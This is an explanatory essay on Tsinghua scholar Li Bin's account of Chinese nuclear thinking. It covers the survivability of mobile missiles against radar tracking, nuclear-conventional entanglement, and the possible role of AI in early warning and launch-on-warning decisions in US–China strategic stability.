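# Li Bin on AI, nuclear command and control, and US–China strategic stability

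## Li Bin's career and account of Chinese nuclear thinking

Li Bin (李彬) is a Chinese physicist and professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on nuclear weapons policy and arms control, and much of his writing in English explains to foreign readers why China, for decades, kept far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia. He discusses artificial intelligence (AI) in only a few places. In a few sentences of *The Revival of Nuclear Competition in an Altered Geopolitical Context*, Li (2020) writes that AI may help a state find its rival's nuclear weapons, may also help the rival hide them, may make decisions on nuclear use more or less stable, and may misread signals as a nuclear threat. How much these effects matter to China depends on what China wants its nuclear weapons for, which Li has written about extensively.

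Li began working on arms control inside China's weapons establishment. In 1990, after two physics degrees at Peking University, he entered the graduate school of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Li Bin* (2001), he studied how to control laser weapons for missile defence, received a doctorate in 1993, and joined the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, where he began studying the technical side of a nuclear test ban. A fellowship paid for a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he trained in international relations, and a year at Princeton. In July 1996 he went to Geneva as a technical adviser to the Chinese team in the last round of talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

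He then set up and ran an arms control division at the institute, left in 1999, and moved to Tsinghua around 2001, where he became founding director of the Arms Control Program. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, announced his appointment in July 2011 (Carnegie Endowment, 2011) and now lists him as a former senior fellow on its *Li Bin* page. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) lists him as a non-resident fellow on its *LI Bin* page.

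Few people in China do this kind of work. Xu Weidi, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), mentions a few small teams in his chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), which also contains the fullest statement of Li's views. Li knows this small community from the inside and also knows its American counterpart. But the community's reasoning may not determine what China builds. Tong Zhao, who edited the book with Li, has since become the main critic of its account. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, reports that the state keeps many of its own nuclear policy experts out of internal deliberations, and that in 2019 even the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department apparently did not know that China was working towards launch on warning. Li's account is therefore good evidence of how Chinese specialists think, but weaker evidence of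 what Xi Jinping and the generals have decided.

### The basic terms

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. In China the order comes from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, summarise the six stages that analysts believe Chinese nuclear forces would pass through. The first is day-to-day readiness, followed by three classes of increasing preparation. At the highest class, designated base commanders are authorised to launch once they receive a formal order. A preparatory order then gives exact timings, and the formal order authorises the launch.

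Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It depends on how many weapons survive the attack and get through the enemy's defences, so a state with a few well-hidden missiles may have it when one with many exposed missiles does not. No first use is China's declared policy never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances.

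In the Western definition, strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability holds when neither side gains much by striking first. If each fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack, both have a reason to strike early. Arms race stability holds when neither side has much incentive to build up its forces. Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, warns that many Chinese use the phrase more generally, for political trust and respect between countries. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, describes an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that the United States and China should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. This can look like stalling to an American negotiator, but it is consistent with the broader Chinese sense of the term.

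### Threats, coercion and technology

Li's chapter in Li and Zhao begins by comparing what the United States and China count as dangers. In the American paradigm, a threat is usually an external enemy, and analysts measure it by capability and intent. Someone who wants missile defences in East Asia must show that North Korea has missiles able to harm the United States, that it intends to do harm, and that the defences would help. Li argues that the Chinese tradition starts from dangerous situations, which he calls security challenges. A challenge need not involve a particular enemy and may have domestic causes. The standard example is technical lagging, which means not having mastered a military technology that others have. Li blames China's lag mostly on its past isolation.

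The two paradigms lead to different judgments of the bunker buster, a nuclear warhead for destroying buried targets that the US government considered developing under George W. Bush. The project was small, and its declared purpose concerned countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, so judged by capability and intent, it gave China no reason to be concerned. Chinese experts were nonetheless very concerned, because a nuclear weapon for battlefield use weakens the taboo against using any nuclear weapon. China is safer when that taboo is strong, since it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

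Li next questions the distinction that American strategists, following Thomas Schelling, draw between two kinds of coercion. Deterrence threatens punishment to stop a rival from acting, and so protects the status quo; compellence threatens punishment to make a rival act, and so changes it. Americans generally regard deterrence as more legitimate. Li objects that the distinction depends on which event one starts from. If a country seizes a neighbour's territory with conventional forces and the neighbour prepares a conventional counterattack, the invader may threaten to respond with nuclear weapons. That threat is deterrence when considered alone, because it preserves the current situation, but together with the invasion it is compellence, because it forces the neighbour to accept the seizure of its territory.

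Many disputes have run for decades, and nobody can say who first upset the status quo. Chinese scholars therefore tend not to separate deterrence from coercion, and the Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, means something close to coercion. Li accepts that the distinction works for a large, isolated conflict such as a surprise nuclear attack. But the example shows how a policy that its owner sincerely calls defensive can serve an aggressor. In a US–China crisis that began small, over a reef or a blockade, each side could believe that it was the one deterring.

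The last contrast concerns why a state develops a weapon technology. If lagging is a danger, a state has reason to master a technology it never intends to deploy. China learned how to build a neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, but chose not to deploy it. After the United States launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme, in 1983, China set up a national high-technology plan partly to keep track of what the Americans might discover. Li calls the fear behind this "science surprise".

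American analysts assess stability by the weapons that a rival has deployed or plans to deploy. In the Chinese view that Li describes, knowledge also matters, because a country that lacks an important technology invites attack. But from outside, research that a state does as insurance looks very much like research that precedes deployment. Li acknowledges this problem in the 2015 article, where he says that Chinese experts fear American breakthroughs, American experts fear that Chinese projects will become deployed systems, and both sides may overreact.

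### From the ideas to the policy

No first use follows most directly from Li's argument about compellence. If nuclear threats in a conventional conflict tend to become compellence, a state that wants only to deter should keep its weapons for answering nuclear attack. The policy also supports the taboo on nuclear use, which protects China. Li is less strict in his 2016 chapter, where he writes that the problem of compellence also shrinks greatly if nuclear weapons deter only nuclear strikes and "extremely damaging conventional strikes". An unconditional pledge rules out a nuclear response to any conventional strike, and critics of Chinese policy challenge it on this point.

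Li explains China's small arsenal by comparing what the two countries want from nuclear weapons. In Li's account, American weapons serve to deter nuclear attack, to win a nuclear war and to maintain hegemony. For deterrence, Li takes from classic stability theory a requirement of about 100 surviving weapons. Winning a war requires far more, because the attacker must destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched, which strategists call damage limitation. Li reasons that one weapon can destroy at most one opposing weapon, and in practice several may have to go to each target, so the attacker needs many times its rival's number. (The one-for-one rule is too strict, since a single hit on a missile with several warheads, or on a submarine in port, destroys more than one.) Maintaining hegemony sets no military limit on numbers, because a state that treats its arsenal as a sign of rank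 will not accept having fewer weapons than any other state. Li says China wants only deterrence, and so needs only about 100 surviving weapons.

Li uses the same distinction to interpret China's promise never to join an arms race. On his reading, the promise covers races for hegemony but not those that grow out of a security dilemma, in which each side arms because the other's arms make it feel unsafe. China could therefore add missiles without breaking the promise if American missile defences threatened its ability to retaliate. Li thought in 2015 that it might not have to, because cheap countermeasures such as decoy warheads could be enough, and he described the alternative as a "moderate increase".

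Li explains China's low alert level through the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both security, meaning protection from deliberate attack, and safety, meaning protection from accident. A planner who thinks in terms of *anquan* weighs the two together. Higher alert might strengthen deterrence, but it also raises the risk of an accidental launch, and Li says that PLA leaders have long criticised a "purely military viewpoint" that would ignore that risk. The word can hardly be the whole explanation, since English speakers also worry about accidental launch. No first use explains more. A force that exists only to retaliate can wait, provided that enough of it survives. Kristensen and colleagues similarly note that missiles in tunnels across vast mountain areas need not be on alert in peacetime to be a credible threat.

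### The build-up since 2020

In spring 2020, when the available estimate of China's arsenal was 280 warheads, Li wrote that the country's nuclear policy and capability were "unchanged". In March 2020, China began building three large missile silo fields in its northern deserts. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the arsenal at about 600 warheads in January 2025 and about 620 in January 2026. The three fields hold 320 silos, and China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon puts the stockpile in the low 600s and says production is slower than in earlier years, but still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

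The SIPRI chapter and the estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* share their two lead authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Kristensen and colleagues also say that they can reach the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They add that American intelligence has overestimated before, citing a 1984 study that projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. Still, commercial satellite images clearly show the silos, and nobody seriously disputes that the arsenal is growing.

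This weakens Li's account less than the headline number suggests, because the account never fixed a total. A simple calculation, which is not Li's own, shows why. Suppose a state owns N warheads, a fraction s of them survives a first strike, and a fraction p of the survivors gets through missile defences. The number that lands is N × s × p. With 280 warheads, one in ten surviving and half of those getting through, 14 land. If the enemy's sensors and interceptors improve until both fractions fall by half, only three or four land, and the state needs 1,120 warheads to get back to 14. The fractions are invented, but halving both quadruples the number of warheads needed whatever their starting values, so a state can quadruple its arsenal while keeping the same modest aim.

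That is only a limited defence, because an account that permits both 280 warheads and 1,120 explains neither number very well. Li never said how large a moderate increase could be, but growth from 280 warheads to about 620, more than double, is hard to call moderate. His expectation that smart, cheap countermeasures might spare China from needing a bigger force has also held up poorly.

The evidence on alert status and doctrine fits Li's account better. Kristensen and Korda think that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and that it stores the vast majority separately from their launchers. China's State Council Information Office restated the country's nuclear policy in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), and Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that China has abandoned no first use. They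 also report that Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces.

Li's claim that China keeps nuclear and conventional roles apart is harder to reconcile with the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either kind of warhead and that China is fielding in growing numbers. The Pentagon also believes China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. If China deploys them, its earlier decision not to deploy the neutron bomb will look more like a response to the circumstances of the time than a settled principle.

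### The critics and Li's answer

Li's chapter in Li and Zhao ends with two possible explanations for China's small arsenal. The first is that China thinks about nuclear weapons much as others do and was merely poor, so a rich China will build as many as the United States and Russia. The second is that China thinks differently, and Li makes the case for this one. Zhao is now much closer to the first, and writes that the belief in China's "special wisdom" about small arsenals does not hold up. Xu Weidi had praised conscious self-restraint in another chapter, but Zhao quotes Mao Zedong on the pointlessness of "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". On this reading, China showed restraint because it was resigned to being unable to compete. The PLA wanted more nimble forces from the 1980s onwards, and under Xi it met few barriers to getting them. Zhao also points to the influence of a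 prestigious weapons industry and to Xi's largely unexamined belief that a stronger arsenal will stabilise relations with Washington.

Zhao's evidence is mixed. The same essay recounts that under Deng Xiaoping officials dropped two types of tactical warhead and shelved the finished neutron bomb because weapons with such a low threshold for use did not fit a focus on deterrence. This is almost exactly Li's argument. But Deng also gave the long-range missile force very little money. For most of China's nuclear history, both poverty and principle were reasons to keep the arsenal small, so the history before 2020 cannot show which mattered more. Zhao now sees behind the build-up a belief, in Semafor's summary, that perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness. This resembles the old fear that lagging in technology invites attack, except that the concern is now the number of weapons.

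Other critics keep more of Li's framework. Gregory Kulacki, an American who contributed a chapter to the 2016 book, wrote about the silos under the blunt title *China Joins the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2021) and expected Chinese diplomats to blame the United States for them. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* (2022) argues that China has significantly recalibrated minimum deterrence, partly in response to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine. It also argues that China wants a secure second strike rather than superiority, which is roughly the kind of race Li's promise always allowed.

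Li came closest to answering this criticism in the 2020 essay, which preceded most of it. He traces China's small arsenal to a rule set by its first leaders, that a few retaliatory warheads would be enough. That is far fewer than the 100 surviving warheads of the 2016 chapter, or the few hundred that US defence secretary Robert McNamara required in the 1960s. The rule's weakness, Li writes, is its lack of redundancy. If only a few warheads would survive, an enemy may think that a little more effort could destroy them all. China therefore needs some margin, he writes, but parity with the United States was out of the question for decades.

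Li did see a reason for growth, though he did not indicate its scale. The prediction about parity still stands. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has stopped repeating, would be less than half the current American stockpile. The supply of bomb material is a better test of the two explanations. Kristensen and colleagues use an estimate that China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium could support about 1,000 warheads. A margin for retaliation might fit within that limit, but a force on the American scale would require producing much more material.

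## Finding mobile missiles and the survival of a small nuclear force

A small nuclear force deters an attack only if the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. For years China relied on secrecy about the size of its arsenal, an approach that Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* calls quantitative ambiguity. An attacker who did not know how many missiles China had could not know whether it had hit them all. As American detection improved, secrecy gave less protection, and China began putting missiles on submarines and trucks. A truck can carry its missile away from a place the enemy has found, but AI that sifts sensor data quickly might let an attacker follow the truck.

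### Li's model of the hunt

Before the current wave of AI, Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, modelled the DF-31, a road-mobile intercontinental missile that was new at the time. He assumed that China would have about 20 of them and would lack an effective early warning system for the next ten to fifteen years. He estimated the launcher's size from photographs, using the standard 2.5-metre width of Chinese trucks for scale, and put its loaded weight at 55.7 tonnes, just under the limit for ordinary roads. Li inferred that China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range so that the missile could use those roads, which would mean that China cared more about survival than about striking power.

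Li first supposed that China has sent its launchers out in a crisis and keeps them moving, but that the United States knows where every launcher is. Warheads from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrive 14 minutes after launch. In that time, a launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour could move to anywhere on the roads within a 4.6-kilometre radius. China had on average 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, so that circle contains about 11 kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away and so covers 5.75 kilometres of road, which means two warheads are enough to cover all the road in the circle.

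Movement alone does not save a missile that the enemy has located. The number of warheads needed for each launcher rises with the square of the launcher's speed. At 40 kilometres an hour, it is 8 on average roads and 16 where roads are very dense. At 90 kilometres an hour, which Li considers technically challenging for such a vehicle, it is 40 to 80. Even at 80 warheads each, 20 launchers would require 1,600, and the United States then had 1,632 submarine warheads of a single type.

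Survival therefore depends on staying hidden. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few missiles in peacetime, with their warheads stored elsewhere, and hide them at new sites. To find them, the United States would have to track each truck all the way to its new site. Satellite cameras cannot see a truck through heavy cloud, so Li modelled a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. The radar would use the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it reflects off something moving towards or away from the observer. Filtering out the reflections with unchanged frequency removes the landscape and leaves the moving vehicles. Each satellite could watch a place for about 13 minutes before the next one took over, and could detect a large truck up to 2,800 kilometres away if the truck was moving towards or away from it at more than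 2.4 kilometres an hour.

Such a radar cannot detect a truck when the satellite is almost directly overhead, more than 70 degrees above the truck's horizon. Tall objects beside the road also block its view from low angles. A row of three-storey buildings hides the truck from any satellite lower than 51 degrees, so the radar can detect it only from between 51 and 70 degrees. Li estimates the chance of detection in this case at less than one in four. On a road lined with trees, the chance is close to zero.

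The radar also loses a truck that crosses its line of sight at nearly a right angle, because the truck is then barely moving towards or away from it. On a straight road this lasts only 36 to 100 seconds. But almost every turn creates such a gap, and at a busy junction the radar cannot distinguish the launcher from the other vehicles that reappear. China could also cover the launcher with a flat-sided cabinet that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. Cutting the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to radar, from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and cutting it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200.

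Li concluded that the radar could not track missiles continuously if China took simple countermeasures like these. He also concluded that a few dozen mobile missiles would not give China a credible minimum deterrent, so neither side could be confident of an advantage. He worried that leaders in both countries might still believe the radar could track the missiles. American leaders might then take more risks in a crisis, and Chinese leaders might start moving their missiles with the warheads on, which would be less safe.

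The geometry still holds, but the model tests one sensor almost in isolation. Li assumed that China would move its launchers in bad weather, when cameras fail. He noted that spies and intercepted communications can reveal a missile, but did not model them. A real attacker would combine all of these sources. Li returned to the subject with Wu Riqiang, a colleague at Tsinghua, in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024). They report that the United States had still not deployed a radar constellation of this kind, but had renewed the effort and might launch a prototype in about a year. They use the 2007 paper for the radar's design but do not repeat its argument that simple countermeasures would defeat the radar, and they warn that a working system would threaten the missiles' survival.

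### Stability between unequal arsenals

The effect of such a system on stability depends on how the stronger side would use it. Li examined this question in a 2008 Chinese article with Nie Hongyi, a PLA officer who was then his doctoral student. The Union of Concerned Scientists translated it the next year as *An Investigation of China–U.S. Strategic Stability* (Li and Nie, 2009). Li and Nie argue that the usual theory does not fit two very unequal powers, because it grew out of rough parity between the United States and the Soviet Union.

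The usual theory holds that a state able to destroy its rival's weapons may be tempted to do so. Li and Nie answer that a taboo restrains nuclear states. They cite the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, in which nuclear states did not use nuclear weapons, although the theory predicts that a state facing defeat in a conventional war, with no fear of retaliation, is likely to use them. The taboo does not prevent the stronger side from making threats, so Li and Nie judge crisis stability by whether an imbalance gives the United States more power to coerce China, rather than by the usual test of whether it makes war more likely.

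One objection is that if the taboo is strong enough to rule out an attack, a threat to attack should not frighten anyone. Li and Nie could reply that even a small chance of nuclear use is frightening, which is how most nuclear threats work. On that view, a technology can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a threat requires only a leader who thinks it does. With space-based radar, for example, Li and Nie point out that it would be hard for China to know whether its missiles were being followed, and for the United States to know whether it had lost track of them.

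Arms race stability changes too. The weaker side gains little from a few more missiles, because a first strike would destroy most of them. Decoys and camouflage are cheaper, but nobody can be certain which will work, so China has to prepare several methods and leave room for error. Li and Nie add that better American sensors make China more anxious about openness and put pressure on its low-alert policy. The fear of lagging technically adds to these pressures. In January 2007, China conducted a space test using the same hit-to-kill technique as American missile defences, and Li and Nie expect it to follow other American technologies in the same way.

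The last two parts of Li and Nie's framework are the strength of the nuclear taboo and the level of trust and communication between the two governments. Including them places the article between the two Chinese schools of thought that a Brookings essay describes. The holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses "strategic stability" in a broad sense, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The reductionist school, under which the essay cites Li's 2006 textbook, keeps to the narrower Western definition. Li and Nie are closer to the reductionists because they include trust and the taboo only for their effect on the risk of nuclear war.

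The difference matters in practice because the two governments now use "strategic stability" in its broad sense. In May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Da (2026) writes in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* that this does not mean nuclear détente. The two leaders could keep the agreement while the competition between sensors and launchers continued.

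Li and Wu argue that this competition may matter more than the number of warheads. They use estimates of 5,244 warheads for the United States and 500 for China. Changing either figure by half, in their view, would not much affect how well China's weapons survive a first strike, but better American intelligence would.

### What AI could change

There is little public evidence of how well AI can track mobile missiles, partly because the work is secret. Li and Wu's concrete example is AI that helps uncrewed vessels hunt submarines. One of these vessels, the Sea Hunter, can operate for three months without human intervention. They say only that AI may become part of the competition on land. After the United States announced its Golden Dome missile defence programme in 2025, Brookings still described monitoring mobile missiles from space as something the country was attempting to develop.

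Judging from the task itself, AI could pick likely launchers out of a great many images, match a vehicle that disappears with one that reappears, and combine radar, cameras and radio intercepts so that one covers another's blind spots, though it cannot make a radar see through a hill. Li's busy junction is an example of the matching problem.

Small improvements in matching could greatly increase the chance of tracking a launcher for a whole day. In Li's constellation, a new satellite takes over about every 13 minutes, or 112 times a day. As a hypothetical example, if the system kept track of the right vehicle in 99% of handovers, it would have about a 32% chance of following a launcher all day. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 89%.

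The same arithmetic supports those who doubt that mobile missiles are in danger. China has to break the track only once, can choose where to do it, and can use AI to design decoys that fool the software. Li noted in 2020 that AI may help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is looking. According to Asia Times, analysts also disagree about whether an attacker could realistically destroy silos and mobile launchers with conventional weapons and use missile defences to stop any missiles that survived. It says that such an attack could in principle leave a state unable to retaliate, and that Chinese planners take it seriously despite the disagreement.

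A disarming attack also has to destroy every launcher, or nearly every one. To use an example that is not Li's, suppose China has 50 launchers and the attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the probability rises to 0.98, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 36%, roughly 70 times as high.

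The weakest assumption in this calculation is that launchers are found or missed independently of each other. Launchers of one type have similar engines, crew training and support convoys, so an AI method that learns to recognise a shared feature may find all of them. Suppose the method has a 90% chance of working against the whole force and a 10% chance of failing against the whole force. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.5% to 90%, so the average can look reassuring even when the risk of losing the whole force is high.

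Correlation is also a problem for the attacker, because all 50 launchers survive if China discovers the shared feature and changes it, or if the method has a flaw that peacetime tests did not reveal. An attacker who estimates a 90% chance of complete success is accepting a 10% chance of retaliation by the entire force. Most leaders would presumably not take that risk in peacetime, but they might be more tempted in a war they already expected to become nuclear.

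Even five surviving missiles may not be enough to retaliate. Li and Wu put the American homeland defence at 44 to 64 interceptors and assume that it fires four at each incoming warhead, so 64 interceptors could engage 16 warheads. If each of the five missiles carried one warhead, the defence could fire at all of them, though decoys might use up many of its interceptors. Chinese specialists therefore worry about tracking and missile defence together.

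### Entanglement

An attacker could also threaten nuclear weapons by accident during a conventional war. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) use "entanglement" to mean interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains. Some weapons can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, some conventional missiles look like nuclear ones, and some satellites and radars support both nuclear and conventional operations. Conventional and cyber weapons can also threaten nuclear forces and their command systems.

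A conventional conflict could make China fear for its nuclear deterrent. The United States might attack a communications system to win a conventional battle, and China might see the attack as preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces. American forces hunting conventional missiles might also destroy nuclear ones that look similar. Acton and colleagues do not discuss AI, but an AI system trained to recognise launchers could make this mistake quickly and many times over. China might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, and the United States might take that for preparation to use them. In 2007 Li advised moving missiles in peacetime, partly to avoid sending such a signal.

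China might destroy American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through regional defences, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Even if it did not, it might fear losing the ability to limit damage in a later nuclear war, because finding mobile missiles requires sophisticated satellites and communications, many of which also serve conventional operations. Acton and colleagues call the period before that ability disappears the damage-limitation window, and warn that the United States might escalate before it closes. Better tracking could therefore make a crisis less stable for the United States too, since it may feel it has to use the capability before losing it.

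Acton and colleagues recommend starting with steps that each country can take alone. Governments should warn leaders that they may misread an opponent, study the risks of entanglement, and consider those risks when they buy weapons and plan wars. Talks could follow, first to compare assessments and later to discuss measures such as a joint statement on attacks against nuclear command systems. Fully separating nuclear from conventional forces would be harder. China might be reluctant because mixing them helps to deter American attacks on its conventional missiles, and because the PLA would find separation difficult to organise.

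The three signed this paper jointly, so their differences are clearer in the longer volume that preceded it, *Entanglement* (2017). Zhao and Li wrote the Chinese chapter, and James Acton, an American nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, wrote the conclusion. Zhao and Li judged the risks real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believed, because of Chinese policy choices. They reported that most Chinese experts have complete faith in no first use, and that many think the way a state deploys a technology matters more than the technology itself. Acton stressed that believing accidental escalation is unlikely makes it more likely, since leaders then take fewer precautions and assume the worst about ambiguous events. The two positions are compatible, and Li and Zhao endorsed Acton's point in 2018, but the positions lead to different priorities, because a government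 that trusts its own restraint will see less urgency in changing how it organises its forces.

In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang finds that Beijing is increasingly worried about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between traditional and modern warfare. But according to the introduction to Wu's *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), China has so far not taken up the arms control initiatives that many American observers hoped it would embrace as its arsenal grew.

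## Early warning, launch on warning and the use of AI

A state that fears losing its missiles to a first strike can hide them better or plan to launch them before the attack lands. China has been building the means for the second option, which Western analysts call launch on warning and Chinese analysts call early warning counterstrike. This option leaves only minutes to interpret a great deal of sensor data, so many specialists expect AI to have a role.

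### Li on alert levels and false warnings

The argument about accidents in Li's 2015 article defending China's low alert level also applies to launch on warning, because a missile that must be launched within minutes has to be kept ready with its warhead attached. The article does not discuss launch on warning by name.

Li's 2020 essay describes several ways a warning can go wrong. Li writes that early-warning satellites matter to nuclear decisions and are vulnerable to attack, and that a state may mistake some space activities for a nuclear attack. A cyber operation could create a false alert and lead a state to retaliate for an attack that never happened. A cyber operation meant to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons could trigger their launch. Li also lists AI as a technology that may misdiagnose signals, but he does not say what kind of system he has in mind or how the error would arise.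 He proposes that experts from several disciplines look for such faults, and that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty develop codes of conduct and share them with other nuclear-armed states.

Li also co-wrote a longer treatment with six others, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), which came out of a three-year dialogue between American and Chinese specialists and gives the group's joint judgments. The group expects false warnings to become more likely as states build AI into nuclear command and control. These systems mix old and new parts that few people fully understand, and AI could make them harder to follow even for their own operators. A state that is anxious about its weapons may then adopt launch on warning or authorise local commanders in advance to launch, and the group thinks either would make a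 crisis more dangerous. If the state has lost confidence in its command system, it may also turn to AI for analysis and decisions, which would add a new source of error.

Perkovich and colleagues suggest that China could reassure the United States that it will not mate warheads to missiles, delegate launch authority or practise launch on warning. A few lines later they say both countries might consider delegation as a hedge against cyber attack. The inconsistency may reflect a compromise among the seven authors.

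### From a warning to a launch

Zhao (2015) estimated in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* that an intercontinental missile takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach China from the United States. Since carrying out a launch order also takes time, leaders would have about 15 minutes at most to decide. The 14-minute submarine strike in Li's 2007 model would leave them almost no time.

The first sign of a missile attack is the heat of the rocket engines, which infrared satellites detect. Other infrared sources can cause false alarms. In 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. AI could learn to tell such sources apart. Richter and Tom (2026) report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that PLA-affiliated researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites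 and how to suppress them. But no state has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a model on, so developers have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations. A Chinese observer cited by the Jamestown Foundation in June 2025 worries that the shortage of good training data will make AI unreliable in nuclear systems.

An enemy can also interfere with the satellites. Perkovich and colleagues raise the possibility of an agreement that would ban spoofing them, which means feeding them false data, but still allow jamming. Successful spoofing shows operators missiles that do not exist. Jamming is also dangerous, but operators who lose a signal at least know that something is wrong.

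Ground radars then pick up the missiles as they rise above the horizon, and measure their paths. AI could help classify the objects and separate warheads from decoys, but it could also give an enemy a new weakness to exploit. The Jamestown article describes a concern in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that an adversary who knows how a model weighs information could show or hide things to mislead it.

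Officers next have to assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and what it is aimed at. Software can project where the missiles will land, but neither satellites nor radars can detect whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. Zhao asks what China should do if it cannot tell whether incoming missiles are nuclear, or whether they are aimed at its nuclear weapons or at other military assets nearby. AI cannot settle this because the sensor data does not contain the necessary information. If China launched nuclear weapons in response to a conventional strike or a false alarm, it would have used them first, contrary to its no-first-use pledge, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating.

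The assessment also draws on intelligence from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped this intelligence. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries more about this indirect influence than about a machine with launch authority, an obvious danger that is fairly easy to prohibit. An error in one model can pass into the next, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much (automation bias). Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

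The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the Central Military Commission. Some Chinese scholars expect AI to offer commanders a set of possible responses. The 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden on human control covers the decision, but it does not specify how much of the evidence or how many of the options may come from AI. If AI shortens the assessment by three minutes, leaders gain three minutes to think, but the extra time helps only if they have a way to question the result.

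The final step is sending the order to launch. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, cites an analysis suggesting that the order would probably pass from the commission straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. AI would add little to this step, and automating it would remove the last chance to stop a mistake. Perkovich and colleagues give the example of Dead Hand, a Soviet system that could launch missiles automatically in extreme circumstances. It was meant to make retaliation more certain, but it also added a way for a war to start by accident.

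It is hard to establish how much of this AI already does. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Saalman's survey lists Chinese radars and early warning platforms among the systems in which AI helps with decisions and situational awareness. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces. The survey relies heavily on technical journals, industry reports and the media because Beijing publishes so little. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) find both governments opaque on the subject in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0*.

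### China's move towards launch on warning

China designed its command system for slower retaliation than launch on warning. Cunningham (2020) traces the system's priorities to regulations that the Central Military Commission issued in 1967, which called for strict central control and the ability to ride out a nuclear attack. Chinese leaders chose strict control when it conflicted with the survival of the missiles. As late as 2015, Zhao reported a general belief that China would retaliate days or even a week after an attack.

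China's defence white papers had referred to "rapid response" since 2004, and the 2015 edition added that China would improve its strategic early warning. Zhao thought this could mean a step towards launch on warning, sensors for missile defence, or simply better intelligence about an enemy's preparations for war. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that China was discussing high alert for the first time, and cautioned that American and Soviet warning systems had been especially unreliable in their early years.

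In 2019, a Chinese foreign ministry official publicly criticised launch on warning, less than two weeks after Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China with an early warning system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*. The criticism may well have been sincere, since Zhao reports that even the ministry's arms control chief apparently did not know of the plans that year.

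The evidence for the capability is now strong. In December 2025, the Pentagon assessed that China detects incoming intercontinental missiles with several large ground radars and infrared satellites, which allow it to launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. In 2007, Li expected China to lack an effective system for another ten to fifteen years, which was about right. Zhao, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction in an Era of Great Power Rivalry*, counts China as the latest country to adopt launch on warning, after the United States and Russia.

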